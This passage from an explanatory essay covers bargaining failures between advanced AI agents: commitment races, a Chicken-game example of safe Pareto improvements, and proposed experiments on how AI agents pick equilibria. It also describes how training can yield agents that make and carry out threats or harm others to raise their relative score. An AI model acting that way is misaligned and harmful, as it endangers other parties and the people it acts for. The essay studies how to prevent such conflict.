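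Advanced agents might be able to remove the first two causes. If revealing everything it knows would expose a weakness, an agent could let a copy of its rival inspect a copy of itself, and the copies could report back only what the agents need to reach a deal. An agent could also build a successor whose goal is to carry out a treaty.

Clifton gives three reasons why agents might still fail to do this. An agent that pauses to build a more transparent successor may fall behind its rivals. AI systems may become able to start a destructive conflict before they can inspect one another or redesign themselves. And some agents may be so complex that others can learn how willing they are to fight only by running resource-intensive simulations of them. The first two reasons apply mainly to the early years of advanced AI, when present systems may be a better guide than an ideal reasoner.

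Transparency cannot remove the third cause, because agents may have to commit before they know what others have committed to. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda* describes two AI systems that can each lock a successor into demanding 60% of some resource, but can verify the other's commitment only after a delay. Both may lock in the demand and then discover that they have a conflict.

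Neither has to be foolish to do this. Suppose a clash is worth nothing, two flexible systems split the resource equally, and a flexible system accepts 40% from a locked one. If a system thinks the other will be flexible with probability *f*, its expected shares are

lock in the demand: 60*f*

stay flexible: 50*f* + 40(1 − *f*)

Locking in is better whenever *f*, the probability that the other system will be flexible, is above 0.8. If each system is 85% sure that the other will be flexible, both lock in, which is the best choice given their beliefs. Being able to prove that they locked in does not help them once both have done so.

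Clifton also warns that partial progress could be harmful. Agents that become somewhat better at making credible commitments may make more threats, and carry out more of them, before they become good enough to avoid conflict. Training can also produce agents that seek conflict. If developers select the agents that score highest relative to their opponents, an agent can do well by harming others even if it also harms itself somewhat.

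### Living with unpredictable choices

In *Promises Made, Promises Kept*, Sauerberg and Oesterheld (2025) call equilibrium selection "an unsolved and arguably unsolvable problem", so they look for safe Pareto improvements, which don't depend on which equilibrium the agents choose. The version in the section on commitments required each owner to check the other's instructions to its agent. Theirs instead uses promises that others can check afterwards just by watching what happened.

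In one example, melting ice opens a sea route between two countries. Each can claim the disputed part by sending its navy or making an announcement.

| | Announcement | Navy |
|---|---|---|
| **Announcement** | 2, 2 | 0, 5 |
| **Navy** | 5, 0 | −10, −10 |

This is a game of Chicken. Each country may expect to be the one that gets 5, so they can't agree on a settlement. Instead, they agree to write "announcement" or "navy" on a piece of paper and reveal their papers together. A binding agreement then turns each pair of papers into a real outcome, sometimes using a lottery, so that a payoff of *v* in the original game becomes 0.6*v* + 2. The 5 stays at 5, the 0 becomes 2, the 2 becomes 3.2, and the −10 becomes −4. (The paper's table gives −5.5 for the last of these, which does not fit its formula but is still better than −10.)

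The countries have the same incentives in both games. Each should choose "navy" only if it thinks the other will do so with a probability below 3/13. If they play the paper game exactly as they would have played the real one, neither can end up worse off.

The method assumes that players treat two games with the same structure in the same way, which is plausible for careful reasoners but untested for most AI agents. If Sauerberg and Oesterheld are right, even very capable agents can't be relied on to select the same equilibrium, and the best available remedy is to prepare for cases in which they select different ones.

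### Evidence that would separate these views

The disagreement is partly about which game the agents are in. If present failures only reflect immaturity, more capable agents should stop failing in every kind of game. If Clifton and Oesterheld are right, failures should almost disappear in games like the stag hunt but continue where agents want different equilibria. If Trivedi and colleagues are right, agents trained in the usual way should keep failing even as they become more capable, especially when others can adapt to them.

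A gradient learner's result depends heavily on where it starts. One useful experiment would test whether the same is true of capable agents by putting the same model into groups that can all talk but have different histories, some with a long record of hunting hare and others of hunting stag. If the agents ended up hunting stag whatever their group's history, the calculations about gradient learners would no longer be a good guide to their behaviour.

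A harder test would pair agents from different companies in a bargaining game with two defensible settlements, such as one that gives the highest total payoff and one that splits the payoff equally. Using copies of one model, like the Mythos 5 agents that almost always reached a truce, would make this test too easy.

Researchers could also vary what the agents can verify. They could let agents lock in demands and have each agent see the other's commitment either immediately or after a delay. If most conflicts come from hidden information and broken promises, better verification should prevent most conflicts even with a delay. If incompatible commitments are the main cause, conflicts should continue as long as agents must commit before seeing each other's commitments.

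Repeating these tests with successive versions of the same models would show whether the failure rate keeps falling towards zero or levels off.
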